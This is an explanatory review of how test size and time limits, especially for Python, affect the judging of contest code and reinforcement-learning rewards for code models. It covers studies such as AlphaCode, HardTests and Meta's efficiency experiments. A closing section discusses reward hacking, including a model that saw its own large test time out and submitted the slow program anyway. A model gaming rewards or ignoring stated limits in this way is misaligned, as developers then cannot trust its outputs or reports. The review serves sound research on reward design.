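Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, so it falls when correct Python programs time out. The true negative rate is the share of bad programs that the judge rejects, so it falls when slow programs pass. J is recall plus the true negative rate minus 1, and it determines whether training favours good programs.

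Precision also depends on how many of the programs are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of bad ones. If 50 of 100 programs are correct, it accepts 45 correct programs and 5 bad ones, for a precision of 90%. If only 10 are correct, it accepts 9 correct programs and 9 bad ones, and precision drops to 50% even though the judge's acceptance rates are the same. Precision therefore tends to be low for weak models and hard problems.

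Most audits treat the original contest's verdict as the truth, which obscures part of the conflict between C++ time limits and Python solutions. In the earlier example, the intended algorithm takes 5 seconds as a Python loop and the contest allows 2, so the contest rejects the loop and an audit labels it a bad program. If a dataset's judge allows 8 seconds and accepts it, the audit records a false positive, even though the longer limit gave the fairer verdict. The audit's correct Python programs also include only those that were fast enough for the contest, so recall on them doesn't measure how many slower programs with the intended algorithm a judge would reject.

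### AlphaCode's slow positives

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, avoided this problem by checking programs by hand. For each dataset, they picked 50 problems that one of their smaller models had solved according to the tests, and examined one accepted program per problem. They report the share of programs that gave wrong answers and the share that were either wrong or too slow. Subtracting the first from the second gives the share of slow positives, which are accepted programs that give correct answers but run too slowly.

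| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong answers | Slow positives | Wrong or slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| CodeContests before improvements | 12 | 62% | 26% | 88% |
| CodeContests as released | 204 | 4% | 42% | 46% |

Later papers sometimes misquote the last figure. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) states that 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests' tests are correct but too slow, and the AlphaCode paper's appendix also gives 46% as the slow positive rate. Slow programs alone make up 42%, or 21 programs out of 50. With so few programs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 56%.

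CodeContests' extra tests removed most of the programs that gave wrong answers but fewer of the slow ones. Among accepted programs that gave right answers, the slow share fell from 68% (13 of 19) to 44% (21 of 48). Li, Choi and colleagues made the new tests by changing existing ones, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping characters in a string. Most of the existing inputs were short, because Codeforces doesn't show tests longer than about 400 characters in full, and these changes barely affect an input's length. A 400-character input can hold a list of at most about 200 numbers, which even a quadratic C++ program can process in a fraction of a millisecond.

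Loose time limits probably didn't cause the slow positives, because the researchers applied each problem's own limit and mention no extra time for Python. Their model wrote half of its programs in Python and half in C++, but they don't say how many of the slow positives were in each language.

The 42% also comes from a model that wrote a million programs for each CodeContests problem, which gave slow programs many chances to be accepted. The audit covered only problems with at least one accepted program. The rate could be quite different for a model that submits one program per problem.

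Slow positives may also have distorted AlphaCode's benchmark scores. Its largest model solved 7.8% of the validation problems rated 2400 to 2700 but 31.6% of the much harder ones rated 3200 to 3500. The researchers attribute this to slow positives and the small number of problems, only eight in the hardest group. On the test set, the same model solved none of the hardest problems.

### Larger tests and tests designed to be slow

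HardTests (He et al.) is a dataset of 26,600 contest problems with tests designed to catch more of these programs. For each problem, a language model directly writes ten inputs of at most 300 characters each. It also writes a program that generates random inputs across the whole permitted range, and others that generate inputs designed to break brute-force or careless solutions. Up to eight human-written solutions supply the expected outputs.

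The researchers compared these tests with those in CodeContests and TACO, another dataset of contest problems. Three language models each wrote ten programs for each of 1,253 Codeforces and AtCoder problems. The researchers ran the AtCoder programs on the site's official tests and submitted a sample of the Codeforces programs to Codeforces. For human programs, they used ten Python submissions to each of 800 Codeforces problems, along with Codeforces' verdicts. The table shows precision and recall as percentages, averaged over four difficulty levels.

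| Programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests, small tests only | HardTests, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 42.4 / 92.3 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 / 78.9 | 61.8 / 89.6 | 53.1 / 97.2 | 81.5 / 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 80.9 / 97.7 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| Human Python submissions | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 62.7 / 94.2 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

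The full set of tests has by far the highest precision on the three models' programs. On human Python submissions, its precision is slightly lower than TACO's, but its recall is much higher. The researchers suggest that larger tests help most with weak programmers, who more often write correct but slow programs. Timeouts made up 30.0% of the models' incorrect programs and 14.9% of the human ones.

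That comparison shows little about the effect of language, because the human programs were all in Python and covered different problems, while the examples of model programs in the paper's comparison with TACO are in C++. Still, a submission that gave a wrong answer deserved to fail, so at most 14.9% of these rejected Python submissions could have been good programs that failed unfairly under Codeforces' limits. The true share is probably lower, since many of the timeouts must have come from slow algorithms. Contestants may also avoid Python on problems where they expect it to time out.

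The results for Codeforces may exaggerate the errors of all three datasets. The researchers submitted half of a problem's programs when the datasets disagreed about them, but only 5% when the datasets agreed. The researchers don't mention correcting for this difference, and without a correction the disputed cases would count ten times as heavily as the others.

#### A quadratic program that small tests accept

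AtCoder problem ABC117C gives a list of up to 200,000 numbers and asks for the sum of the products of all pairs, reduced modulo a large prime. A program can avoid looking at every pair by using the identity

Σᵢ﹤ⱼ AᵢAⱼ = ((Σ Aᵢ)² − Σ Aᵢ²) / 2

which takes one pass over the list. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B instead wrote a C++ program that multiplies every pair. For 200,000 numbers that means 20 billion products, or about 200 seconds at 100 million a second.

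This program failed AtCoder's tests but passed TACO's tests and the small HardTests inputs. An input of 300 characters holds at most about 150 numbers, which make about 11,000 pairs, too few for any practical time limit to catch the program. The random generator runs 20 times, each time choosing a list length between 2 and 200,000. With a 2-second limit, the program would pass only on lists shorter than about 20,000, so it would almost certainly fail at least one of the 20 tests.

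Large tests on this problem don't make Python solutions that use the identity time out. By the same rough estimate, a Python loop 50 times slower than C++ would still apply the identity to 200,000 numbers in about a tenth of a second.

Large inputs don't always expose a slow program. In problem ABC139C, a program is given the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and must find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's program tries every starting square and walks until the height rises. On random heights, each walk ends after fewer than two comparisons on average, so the program finishes quickly even on the largest input. But if the heights fall steadily, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program needs about 5 billion comparisons. Only the inputs designed to make brute-force programs time out included such a row.

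Such inputs can matter more than large random ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs at the second-easiest level, precision was 44% with small tests only. Adding random inputs raised it to 53%, and adding the designed inputs raised it to 95%. Recall fell from 99.3% to 98.3%.

#### A slow positive in Python

A Python program that uses ordinary loops can also be a slow positive if the tests are small enough. In an example from He and colleagues, the task is to find the most expensive permitted combination of a main dish and a side dish, with up to 100,000 of each. The Python program checks every pair, which could mean 10 billion checks, but none of the tests had more than five dishes of either kind. The tests came from AceCoder, an earlier system in which a language model writes inputs and outputs together.

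The researchers also tried a method for problems that have no known solution. A language model writes a brute-force program to supply the answers for small inputs. Brute force would take too long on the largest input, so that test has no expected answer, and a program passes it by finishing in time. On 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 programs each, this method and the small designed inputs accepted 17.7% of bad programs, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder. They rejected 2.2% of correct programs, compared with 2.6% for AceCoder, so the added test of running time didn't increase false negatives overall.

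### Correct programs rejected for time

The HardTests results also give a rough upper limit on how often larger tests reject correct Python. With only the small tests, the judge accepted 94.2% of the correct human submissions. Few of the 5.8% it rejected are likely to have timed out, because inputs of 300 characters rarely take long to process. With all the tests it accepted 93.0%, so the larger and designed inputs added 1.2 percentage points of false negatives, about a sixth of the total. At the hardest level they added 2.4 points. Timeouts can explain at most this increase, and faulty tests may explain some of it.

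This is encouraging for using full-sized tests, but it covers only Python programs that had already passed on Codeforces, usually within a strict limit. Models are likely to write some slower Python programs. He and colleagues also don't state their time limits, so developers can't tell whether the same tests would be as harmless under a different limit.

Another of their experiments, which includes a clear case of a good program timing out, compared HardTests with SymPrompt on 163 programs written by GPT-4o. SymPrompt generates tests to exercise as many parts of a program as possible. The published percentages correspond to the counts below, from which J is calculated.

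| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Bad programs accepted | Precision | Recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymPrompt | 71 of 75 | 43 of 88 | 62.3% | 94.7% | 0.46 |
| HardTests | 68 of 75 | 3 of 88 | 95.8% | 90.7% | 0.87 |

HardTests accepted 40 fewer bad programs but rejected three more correct ones. One problem, Codeforces 191C, involves paths through a tree with up to 100,000 nodes. SymPrompt's largest tree had eight nodes, so its tests accepted three slow programs along with a correct one. HardTests rejected all four, the correct one because the time limit was too tight. The researchers suggest slightly smaller inputs or a processor closer to the one that Codeforces uses. They don't give the correct program's language, so this case shows that a time limit can reject a good algorithm, but it doesn't show that Python was the cause.

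By the measure J, the trade was clearly worthwhile, unless the rejected programs all belonged to one type of problem.

### Invalid tests and missing checkers

A much larger audit found far more false negatives in CodeContests, but their causes had little to do with speed. Wang and colleagues collected 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect per problem. On more than 4,000 of the problems, CodeContests' tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions. A model trained on such a problem would almost never earn a reward for solving it.

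The researchers give two main reasons why correct programs are rejected. First, many tests break the rules in the problem statement. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to carry out tasks that depend on each other, while the test contains tasks whose dependencies form a circle. Correct programs may crash or print nonsense on such inputs. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed the researchers' validity checks. Second, CodeContests lacks checkers, the small programs that decide whether an output is acceptable when a problem has several right answers. About a quarter of Codeforces problems need one, and without it a judge can reject a correct program for printing a different right answer.

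A time limit too short for Python couldn't produce this pattern by itself. According to Li, Choi and colleagues, a typical CodeContests training problem has about 133 correct programs in C++, 132 in Python and 68 in Java. If every Python program timed out and all the others passed, the judge would still accept about 60% of the correct submissions. For that share to fall to 10%, the judge would have to reject most of the C++ and Java programs too. The only exceptions would be problems with very few correct submissions in other languages.

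The figure of 4,000 problems is still surprising. CodeContests includes a generated test only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it, which should have removed many tests that break correct programs. He and colleagues also found that CodeContests' tests accepted 86% of correct human Python submissions. Their human sample came only from Codeforces, while CodeContests also includes problems from other sites, which may be worse affected. Differences in how the two groups compared outputs or set time limits could also have contributed. Wang and colleagues don't state their time limits for any language, but they gave each running program two processor cores of its own, so random delays probably caused few timeouts.

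The researchers assume that a valid test shouldn't reject a correct solution, so they read low recall as a sign of faulty tests. They don't account for correct programs that time out, which would look the same in their results. This also affects their high-quality subset, which keeps problems where recall and the true negative rate are both at least 90%. If 40% of a problem's correct submissions are in Python and a quarter of those time out, recall falls to 90% even if all the other correct submissions pass. Any more timeouts would remove the problem from the subset, but it would stay if only a fifth of the correct Python programs timed out.

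#### Separating the languages

Neither He and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues split their false negatives by language, so their results can't show how much more often correct Python programs are rejected than correct C++ programs. Comparing recall for C++ and Python submissions to the same CodeContests problem could measure this difference. Invalid tests and missing checkers should affect both languages about equally, so their effects would largely cancel out.

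Suppose a judge accepts 85% of a problem's correct C++ submissions and 65% of its correct Python ones. Faulty tests could explain the 15% of C++ programs that fail, but probably not the further 20 percentage points rejected in Python. Rerunning the rejected Python programs with no time limit would show how many failed only because of the limit.

### Ten times more time

Researchers can also judge the same programs under several time limits and see how many more pass. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested Python programs from 12 recent models this way. Raising the limit from 1 second to 10 increased the average share of problems solved from 28.5% to 31.9%, so only about one in 20 failures at 1 second passed at 10. No model gained more than 5.1 points, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 63.1% to 66.7%.

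The researchers conclude that most failures came from incorrect or broken programs. Their breakdown of failed tests supports this, since 44.1% were crashes, 33.2% wrong answers and 22.7% timeouts. Nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or cut-off code, which a longer time limit would not fix.

However, all of these problems were NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves them in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Programs for such problems often try a number of combinations that doubles with each added item, so ten times more time lets them handle only about three more items. The same increase lets a linear algorithm handle ten times as many items, and a quadratic one about three times as many. A longer limit therefore helps least on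 the kind of problem the researchers tested.

The benchmark pairs each NP-complete problem with a similar one that has an efficient algorithm, such as colouring the same network with two colours. Most contest problems are more like these easier versions, where timeouts made up 30.2% of the failed tests, a larger share than on the NP-complete problems. Sayeedi and colleagues judged the easier versions only with a 2-second limit, so the study doesn't show how many of the programs that timed out would have passed with more time.

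The gains on the NP-complete problems hadn't levelled off either. About 45% of the 3.4-point increase came between 5 and 10 seconds, so more programs might have passed with a longer limit. The researchers didn't test C++, but they say that faster languages could change the result.

Timeouts varied widely between models on the easier versions, as they did in the Codeforces tests by Souza and colleagues. Two of Google's older Gemma models timed out on 60–70% of the tests they failed, while stronger models such as Gemini-3.8-Flash rarely timed out across the benchmark as a whole.

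### Training with more accurate tests

Two of the audits also tested whether more accurate verdicts lead to better models. In one, He et al. trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same roughly 5,000 problems, using either TACO's tests or their own, and then evaluated the copies on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
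| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The difference is small for one attempt but substantial for ten, with which the model trained with HardTests solved 68 problems and the other model solved 60. All the training and testing used C++, so Python's slowness didn't affect either result. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from catching slow programs, because HardTests also accepts more correct programs and has checkers that TACO lacks.

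The researchers also trained the model to imitate its own earlier answers, one for each of 4,989 problems. The model scored about 3 points higher when trained on answers that HardTests had accepted than on answers chosen at random, with either one attempt or ten. Even so, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 38.5% before this training to 36.0% after.

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to compare their high-quality subset with the original CodeContests tests. On LiveCodeBench, the new tests raised the share of easy problems solved from 95.8% to 96.5%, medium ones from 78.6% to 81.2% and hard ones from 32.9% to 34.0%. Since the new tests mainly improved recall, this suggests that rejecting fewer correct programs helps. But Wang and colleagues got this improvement from valid tests and working checkers, without deliberately changing the time limit,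 so it is only indirect evidence that giving correct Python more time would also help.

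## Training experiments with strict and loose efficiency requirements

The training gains from HardTests and CodeContests+ came from several simultaneous improvements, so they don't show the effect of efficiency requirements alone. Two studies by overlapping teams at Meta come closer to isolating it. In one, the researchers trained copies of the same model with rewards that differed only in how large the tests were. In the other, they compared several time limits for Python, including limits taken from the running times of human Python solutions.

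### Rewards that ignore large tests

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models on CodeContests+ problems with six rewards. Five of them follow the rule

Rₖ = 1 if the program passes every test with an input shorter than 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise

for k from 2 to 6. The sixth counts every test. The rewards are nested, so a program that earns a stricter one also earns all the looser ones. With k = 2, only inputs of under 100 characters count, and brute force usually handles those easily.

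Within each comparison, every copy started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and trained on the same problems with the same settings, so any difference between them should come from the reward or from chance. The researchers used one model with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, neither of which had been through reinforcement learning. They trained the larger one in three setups: reasoning before writing a program, calling Python tools while reasoning, and working in a computer terminal.

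The prompts specify Python. One example prompt also states a 2-second limit, but the paper doesn't say what limit the judge enforced or whether Python got extra time. *CWM* (2025), the report on the 32-billion-parameter starting model, describes training in which a program had to pass every test "within the specified time and memory limits". If Zheng's team kept that rule, Python may have had to meet the contest limits with no extra time.

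The researchers then tested every copy on LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and February 2025, using all the benchmark's tests. The judge ran the tests from smallest input to largest, stopped at the first failure and gave each attempt one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | The program passes every test |
| Resource-limit failure | The program exceeds the time or memory limit after passing all smaller tests |
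| Correctness failure | The program gives a wrong answer or crashes within the limits |
| Format error | The answer contains no program that the judge can read |

Stricter rewards led to fewer time and memory failures but more wrong answers. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter model in the reasoning setting after 6,000 training steps. Each figure is an average over three runs, with the standard deviation.

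| Tests that count towards the reward | Resource-limit failures, hard problems | Correctness failures, hard problems | Solved, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 61.7% ± 0.5 |
| All tests | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |

The strict reward halved the resource-limit failures, but wrong answers replaced them, and the solve rate on hard problems barely changed. The smaller model showed the same trade-off on medium problems. This trade-off seems to occur when problems are close to the limit of what a model can solve, because an efficient algorithm for such problems is harder to get right than brute force.

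The size of the test inputs also mattered more than the number of tests. The original CodeContests has more tests than the version of CodeContests+ used here, but most of its inputs are short. Models trained on the original exceeded resource limits on 28.9% of attempts at hard problems, compared with 15.8% for models trained on CodeContests+.

### A hundred times more time

To find bugs hidden by timeouts, Zheng and colleagues reran every program that had exceeded a resource limit, this time with a time limit 100 times as long. Depending on the setting and the reward, 16% to 40% of these programs then passed every test, and 5% to 14% ran out of memory. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of programs for the loosest and strictest rewards. It leaves out a few programs that gave wrong answers or failed in other ways.

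| Setting | Reward | Resource-limit failures | Pass with 100 times the time | Run out of memory | Still time out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Loosest | 153 | 57 | 14 | 72 |
| Reasoning | Strictest | 104 | 36 | 9 | 51 |
| Tool use | Loosest | 140 | 31 | 14 | 81 |
| Tool use | Strictest | 89 | 32 | 9 | 37 |
| Terminal | Loosest | 139 | 37 | 10 | 79 |
| Terminal | Strictest | 69 | 19 | 9 | 36 |

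In the tool-use setting, the strict reward removed more than half of the programs that still timed out, but none of those that only needed up to 100 times longer. In the other two settings, it reduced both groups.

The researchers describe the programs that passed as correct but algorithmically slow. This is probably true of many of them, since allowing 100 times as much time lets a quadratic program handle an input ten times as long. But the extra time also more than makes up for a 50-fold slowdown, so some of the programs may use good algorithms that run slowly in Python.

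For programs that still didn't finish, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the code contained a bug. Across both steps, they reclassified 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures as correctness failures. In the reasoning setting, they reclassified about 27 programs under the loosest reward and 21 under the strictest. Hidden bugs were about equally common under both rewards, so they can't explain why the strict reward produced more wrong answers.

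### Why a flat solve rate can mislead

Even if strict and loose rewards lead to the same solve rate, large tests may not be a waste of computing time, because the benchmark itself may let too many slow programs pass. One of its hard problems, Falling Bars, suggests this. Horizontal bars in a grid drop one row at a time until none can move, and the program must report where each bar ends up.

The copy trained on the smallest tests solved Falling Bars in all five attempts, while the copy trained on all tests gave wrong answers in all five. The paper reproduces one attempt by each, and both began with an efficient method that gave wrong answers. The copy trained on the smallest tests eventually switched to simulating every move, but the copy trained on all tests kept revising the efficient method.

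Zheng and colleagues present the simulation as a correct but slow solution. However, the grid can have 200,000 rows and 200,000 columns. If a bar as wide as the grid falls from top to bottom, the simulation has to check 40 billion cells, which would take hours in Python. The program is therefore probably a slow positive that passed because the benchmark's tests were too small.

The other Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It found that a typical LiveCodeBench test has only tens of characters of input and output. With larger tests, the loosely trained copies would probably have solved fewer problems, and the strict reward would have looked better.

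A second example shows what a model can learn from the strict reward. The task is to find the largest palindrome with n digits that is divisible by k, where n can be 100,000 and k is at most 9. The loosely trained copy started from a row of nines and tried smaller palindromes one by one. For k = 2 and large n, this never finishes in practice. The last digit must be even, so the first must be too, and the program has to go through every palindrome that starts with 9 before it reaches one that works.

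The strictly trained copy also started with brute force, but changed its approach when a test with 100,000 digits timed out. Its new program worked out which remainders the remaining digits could produce, then chose the largest possible digit at each position. The program ran in 0.56 seconds in Python. Even so, the strictly trained copy solved the problem in only one of five attempts, compared with none for the loosely trained copy.

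### Moving between the strict and loose models

Developers can also adjust this trade-off after training by combining the weights of two copies (the numbers that training adjusts):

θ = (1 − α) θ_loose + α θ_strict

An α of 0 gives the loosely trained copy, 1 gives the strictly trained copy, and values in between give a mixture. Values above 1 continue past the strict copy in the same direction, which Zheng and colleagues call extrapolation. As α rose, the models had fewer resource-limit failures and more wrong answers, and this trend continued outside the range from 0 to 1. The solve rate stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5 and fell at more extreme values, mostly because the models reached the length limit before finishing their answers.

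On the 141 problems that both copies solved, the α = 2 copy's correct programs ran 1.14 times faster on average than the strict copy's. On problems where the strict copy's program took more than a second, the speedup was 1.30 times. These gains are useful but much smaller than the slowdown from C++ to Python, so they would bring only programs that narrowly miss the time limit within it.

The researchers also trained a model on the average of the six nested rewards, so a program got a sixth of the full reward for each one it earned. This partial credit didn't avoid the trade-off, and the model had about the same mix of slow programs and wrong answers as models trained with a single reward.

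Another experiment worked somewhat better. The researchers showed the model a failed program with counts of its timeouts and other errors, then trained it to write a better one. In the reasoning setting, this reduced both timeouts and other errors and raised the overall solve rate to 62.6%, compared with 61.2% when the model only got extra attempts. The gains elsewhere were smaller and less consistent.

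### When smaller tests act like a longer time limit

Zheng and colleagues changed the size of the test inputs rather than the time limit, and no single change to the time limit would have the same effect on every program. If a program's running time grows as n^q, making the largest input k times smaller helps it as much as multiplying the time limit by k^q.

| Change to the largest input | Equivalent time multiplier, linear program | Quadratic program | Cubic program |
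|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| A tenth as long | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A thousandth as long | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

For a quadratic program, making the largest input a tenth as long therefore has the same effect as multiplying the time limit by 100, far more than the 2 or 4 that contests use. A multiplier of 4 would probably produce much smaller differences than those in the results above.

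Raising the time limit and shrinking the tests have the most similar effects when good Python programs already finish comfortably and the changes only affect how many slow ones pass. When good Python programs time out, either change can let them pass, but smaller tests also narrow the gap in running time between good and slow programs, while a longer limit does not. In the earlier example, the quadratic Python loop takes 200 seconds, so it still fails when the limit rises from 2 seconds to 8. If the largest input is a tenth as long, the loop takes 2 seconds and just passes the original limit. Removing large tests can also let through programs that give wrong answers or run out of memory only on large inputs.

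Some demanding tests also count under every reward because their input is short. For example, the palindrome problem's largest test consists of two short numbers.

### Time limits taken from human Python solutions

Chambon and colleagues worked entirely in Python. They first timed correct human solutions on the original CodeContests tests, which took 0.088 seconds each on average. Only 0.42% of the tests took more than a second, so even a 2-second limit would almost never stop a correct program. The inputs are so short that the limit would seldom stop slow programs either. Rewarding faster execution on these tests made the programs only slightly faster.

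They therefore built DMC-Optim, a version of CodeContests with much larger tests. For each problem, a language model wrote up to ten programs, each of which generated 15 inputs. The researchers kept a set of 15 only if at least two correct human solutions gave the same outputs on all of them. They used one group of new tests to check correctness and another, with larger inputs, to measure speed. The speed tests took 0.334 seconds on average, and 6.9% took more than a second.

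Some of the generated tests were too demanding for Python. On one problem, new correctness tests accepted only 2 of 17 correct human solutions because most of the others timed out. The researchers then removed correctness tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out. For speed tests, they allowed up to 90% to time out, since those tests are meant to distinguish fast programs from slow ones.

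The researchers ended up with 1,302 problems whose running times varied enough between tests to be informative, and used 1,000 for training and 302 for testing. The selection favours problems that suit Python, because early on they dropped 2,552 of 11,468 problems for which the dataset had no correct Python solution. Some of these may be problems on which Python was too slow for the original contest.

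#### Three ways to set the limit

The simplest method gives every speed test the same limit, such as 0.5 or 2 seconds. The other two methods use the running times of human Python solutions to set a separate limit for each test, so heavier tests get more time and nobody has to estimate how much slower Python is than C++.

A relative limit comes from the fastest solutions on each test, such as the fastest half. The alternative, which the paper calls "ranked-worst", first picks the best solutions across all tests, then uses their slowest time on each test. A small example with four human solutions shows the difference.

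| Solution | Time on test 1 | Time on test 2 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 s | 3 s | 2 |
| B | 2 s | 1 s | 1.5 |
| C | 3 s | 2 s | 2.5 |
| D | 4 s | 4 s | 4 |

If the relative limit comes from the fastest half, it is 2 seconds on both tests, and only B passes both. The best two solutions overall are A and B, so the ranked-worst limits are 2 seconds on test 1 and 3 seconds on test 2, and both solutions pass. Relative limits are stricter than they look because a program must be among the fastest on every test.

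The researchers also tried a reward that has no tight limit and instead ranks each program's running times against those of the human solutions. The table shows how these rewards affected the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the share of attempts that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution. The runs with relative limits stopped after 5,000 steps instead of 10,000 because too many groups had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

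| Reward during training | Correct | Correct and at least median human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Correctness only, all new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| 2 s limit on every speed test | 46.6% | 22.1% |
| 0.5 s limit on every speed test | 47.3% | 29.4% |
| Ranked-worst limits, best 80% of humans | 45.0% | 29.3% |
| Ranked-worst limits, best 50% | 45.7% | 23.6% |
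| Ranked-worst limits, best 20% | 39.2% | 26.6% |
| Relative limits, fastest 50%, half as much training | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| Ranking among the top 30% of humans | 46.2% | 31.3% |

Relative limits did badly, even accounting for their shorter training. A model trained with a similar ranking reward had already reached 40.9% correct and 26.8% at median speed after 5,000 steps. Ranked-worst limits worked well when they came from the best 80% of human solutions, but limits from the best 20% reduced correctness. The result for the best 50% is odd, because both a stricter and a looser setting produced faster programs.

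Ranking did best at median speed, but its lead over the 0.5-second limit is about what the researchers would expect from chance. The score also favours ranking, which uses a similar comparison with human solutions. When the researchers scored the models in 60 ways, the 0.5-second limit came within a point of the best result on 54 of them, and the top-30% ranking reward did so on 52. A simple fixed limit can therefore work about as well as ranking if the tests are large and the limit is well chosen. The 2-second limit was too loose to have much effect.

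Fixed limits are easier to apply because the other methods need many correct Python solutions for every problem. Those solutions also passed the original contests, so limits based on them may be too strict for ordinary Python. Timing errors are another reason to leave a margin.

#### Speed and correctness in the larger model

With the 32-billion-parameter CWM model, ranking raised the share of attempts that were correct and at least as fast as the median human from 30.7% to 50.4%. Correctness barely changed, from 69.8% to 70.2%. Ranked-worst limits from the best 80% of humans did almost as well, with 49.7% of attempts correct and at least as fast as the median human, and 69.9% correct at any speed. The new tests explain part of the improvement, because training on them for correctness alone raised the share that were correct and at least that fast to 35.6%.

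The increase from 30.7% to 50.4% doesn't mean that another 20% of the programs would pass a contest, because the human solutions had all passed their original contests, even though about half of them are slower than the median.

Correctness fell on LiveCodeBench, from 56.4% to 53.9% overall and from 29.8% to 25.8% on hard problems. This resembles the trade-off that Zheng and colleagues found. With ten attempts per problem, the scores were nearly equal, at 66.3% and 65.6%, so the model could still solve most of the same problems, but less reliably.

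The programs became faster mainly through better Python rather than better algorithms. Chambon and colleagues compared the fastest correct programs from the speed-trained model with those from a model trained only for correctness, using a language model to classify the differences in 174 pairs. In 47% of the pairs, the speed-trained model's program was faster because of its input and output handling, and in 34% because of small savings such as avoiding unnecessary lists. Of the cases where its program was faster, only 13% involved a running time that grew more slowly with input size. The classifier had trouble with many pairs, and the ones it couldn't classify may include more changes of algorithm. Still, faster input and output and other small savings can bring a correct Python program under a contest time limit that it narrowly misses.

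### Reward hacking or a badly specified task

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developers intended. Zheng and colleagues use the term for models that learn to write brute-force programs because the tests are small. The term fits best when the prompt states the largest input and the time limit, because the program then breaks a stated requirement and still earns the reward. In the palindrome example, the model trained with loose efficiency requirements ran its own large test, which timed out after 60 seconds, and submitted the program anyway.

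A correct brute-force program would eventually give the right answer for any valid input, unlike a program that contains memorised test answers. It solves the version of the problem that has no efficiency requirement, which is all that the reward checks. The palindrome program may have been the best one the model had, and a human contestant without a better idea might submit it too.

The time limit stated in the prompt therefore matters. Suppose the developers allow Python programs 30 seconds. If the prompt states that limit, a brute-force program that finishes in 20 seconds meets the requirement, and developers who wanted a faster algorithm specified the task badly. If the prompt still states the contest's limit of 2 seconds, the same program breaks the stated limit but earns the full reward, so training could teach the model to ignore the limits it reads. This could happen under the rule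 that Li and colleagues use, which allows at least 10 seconds, if the prompts keep the original limits.

Most slow positives seem better described as the result of a badly specified task, because the developers chose the tests and the time limit and can change both. Simply adding a reward for speed can create a worse problem. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded speed without requiring correct answers, the share of correct programs fell to zero. They got much better results when they rewarded speed only in correct programs.

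*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a reward that depends less on the programming language. Once a program passes every test, a second model estimates how its running time grows with input size and compares that with the best known growth rate. An n log n program in Python can earn the same bonus as one in C++. But a correct Python program that times out never reaches this stage, so the time limit must still be long enough for Python. The second model can also misjudge the program.

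### Changing only Python's time limit

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models with different Python time limits on full-sized tests. In the closest comparison, Chambon and colleagues trained three models on their new correctness tests, once with their usual time limit and once with a longer limit of 10 seconds. The table shows the share of correct programs after training.

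| Model | Usual limit | 10 s limit | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.7% | 46.4% | −0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 56.4% | 59.4% | +3.0 |
| CWM 32B | 71.5% | 71.1% | −0.4 |

Two of the models show no effect. The gain for Qwen 2.5 32B is larger than the chance differences measured for the other two, but the researchers didn't measure chance differences for Qwen 2.5 32B itself. Its score on LiveCodeBench rose by only 0.8 points. The results table doesn't give the usual limit, so it's also unclear how much the limit changed.

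These tests were likely to produce only a small effect, because correct human solutions took more than a second on just 1.5% of them, and the researchers had already removed tests on which many correct solutions timed out. The comparison therefore shows little about problems where the time limit often stops correct Python programs.

The same researchers also scored finished models by running the same Python programs under different time limits. The table shows the LiveCodeBench scores of two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained only for correctness and one trained with the top-30% ranking reward.

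| Time limit | Trained for correctness | Trained for speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| 2 s | 42.0% | 40.2% |
| 1 s | 40.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.5 s | 37.2% | 36.6% |

Raising the time limit from 2 to 10 seconds adds 2.2 points to the score of the model trained for correctness but only 0.4 to that of the model trained for speed. Training a model to write faster Python therefore makes its score depend less on the limit, at least on tests this small. The longer limit also doubles the lead of the model trained for correctness, from 1.8 points to 3.6, so the choice of limit can change the measured gap between models.
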